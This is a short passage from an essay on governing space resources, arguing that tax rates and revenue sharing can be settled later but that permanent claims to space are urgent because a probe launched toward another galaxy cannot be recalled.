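Governments could leave some questions open, as Intelsat's founders did, and decide tax rates and the size of payments when they know how much there is to share. Legislatures can change a tax later if they get it wrong. Permanent claims to space are more urgent, because nobody can call back a probe that has left for another galaxy at close to the speed of light.
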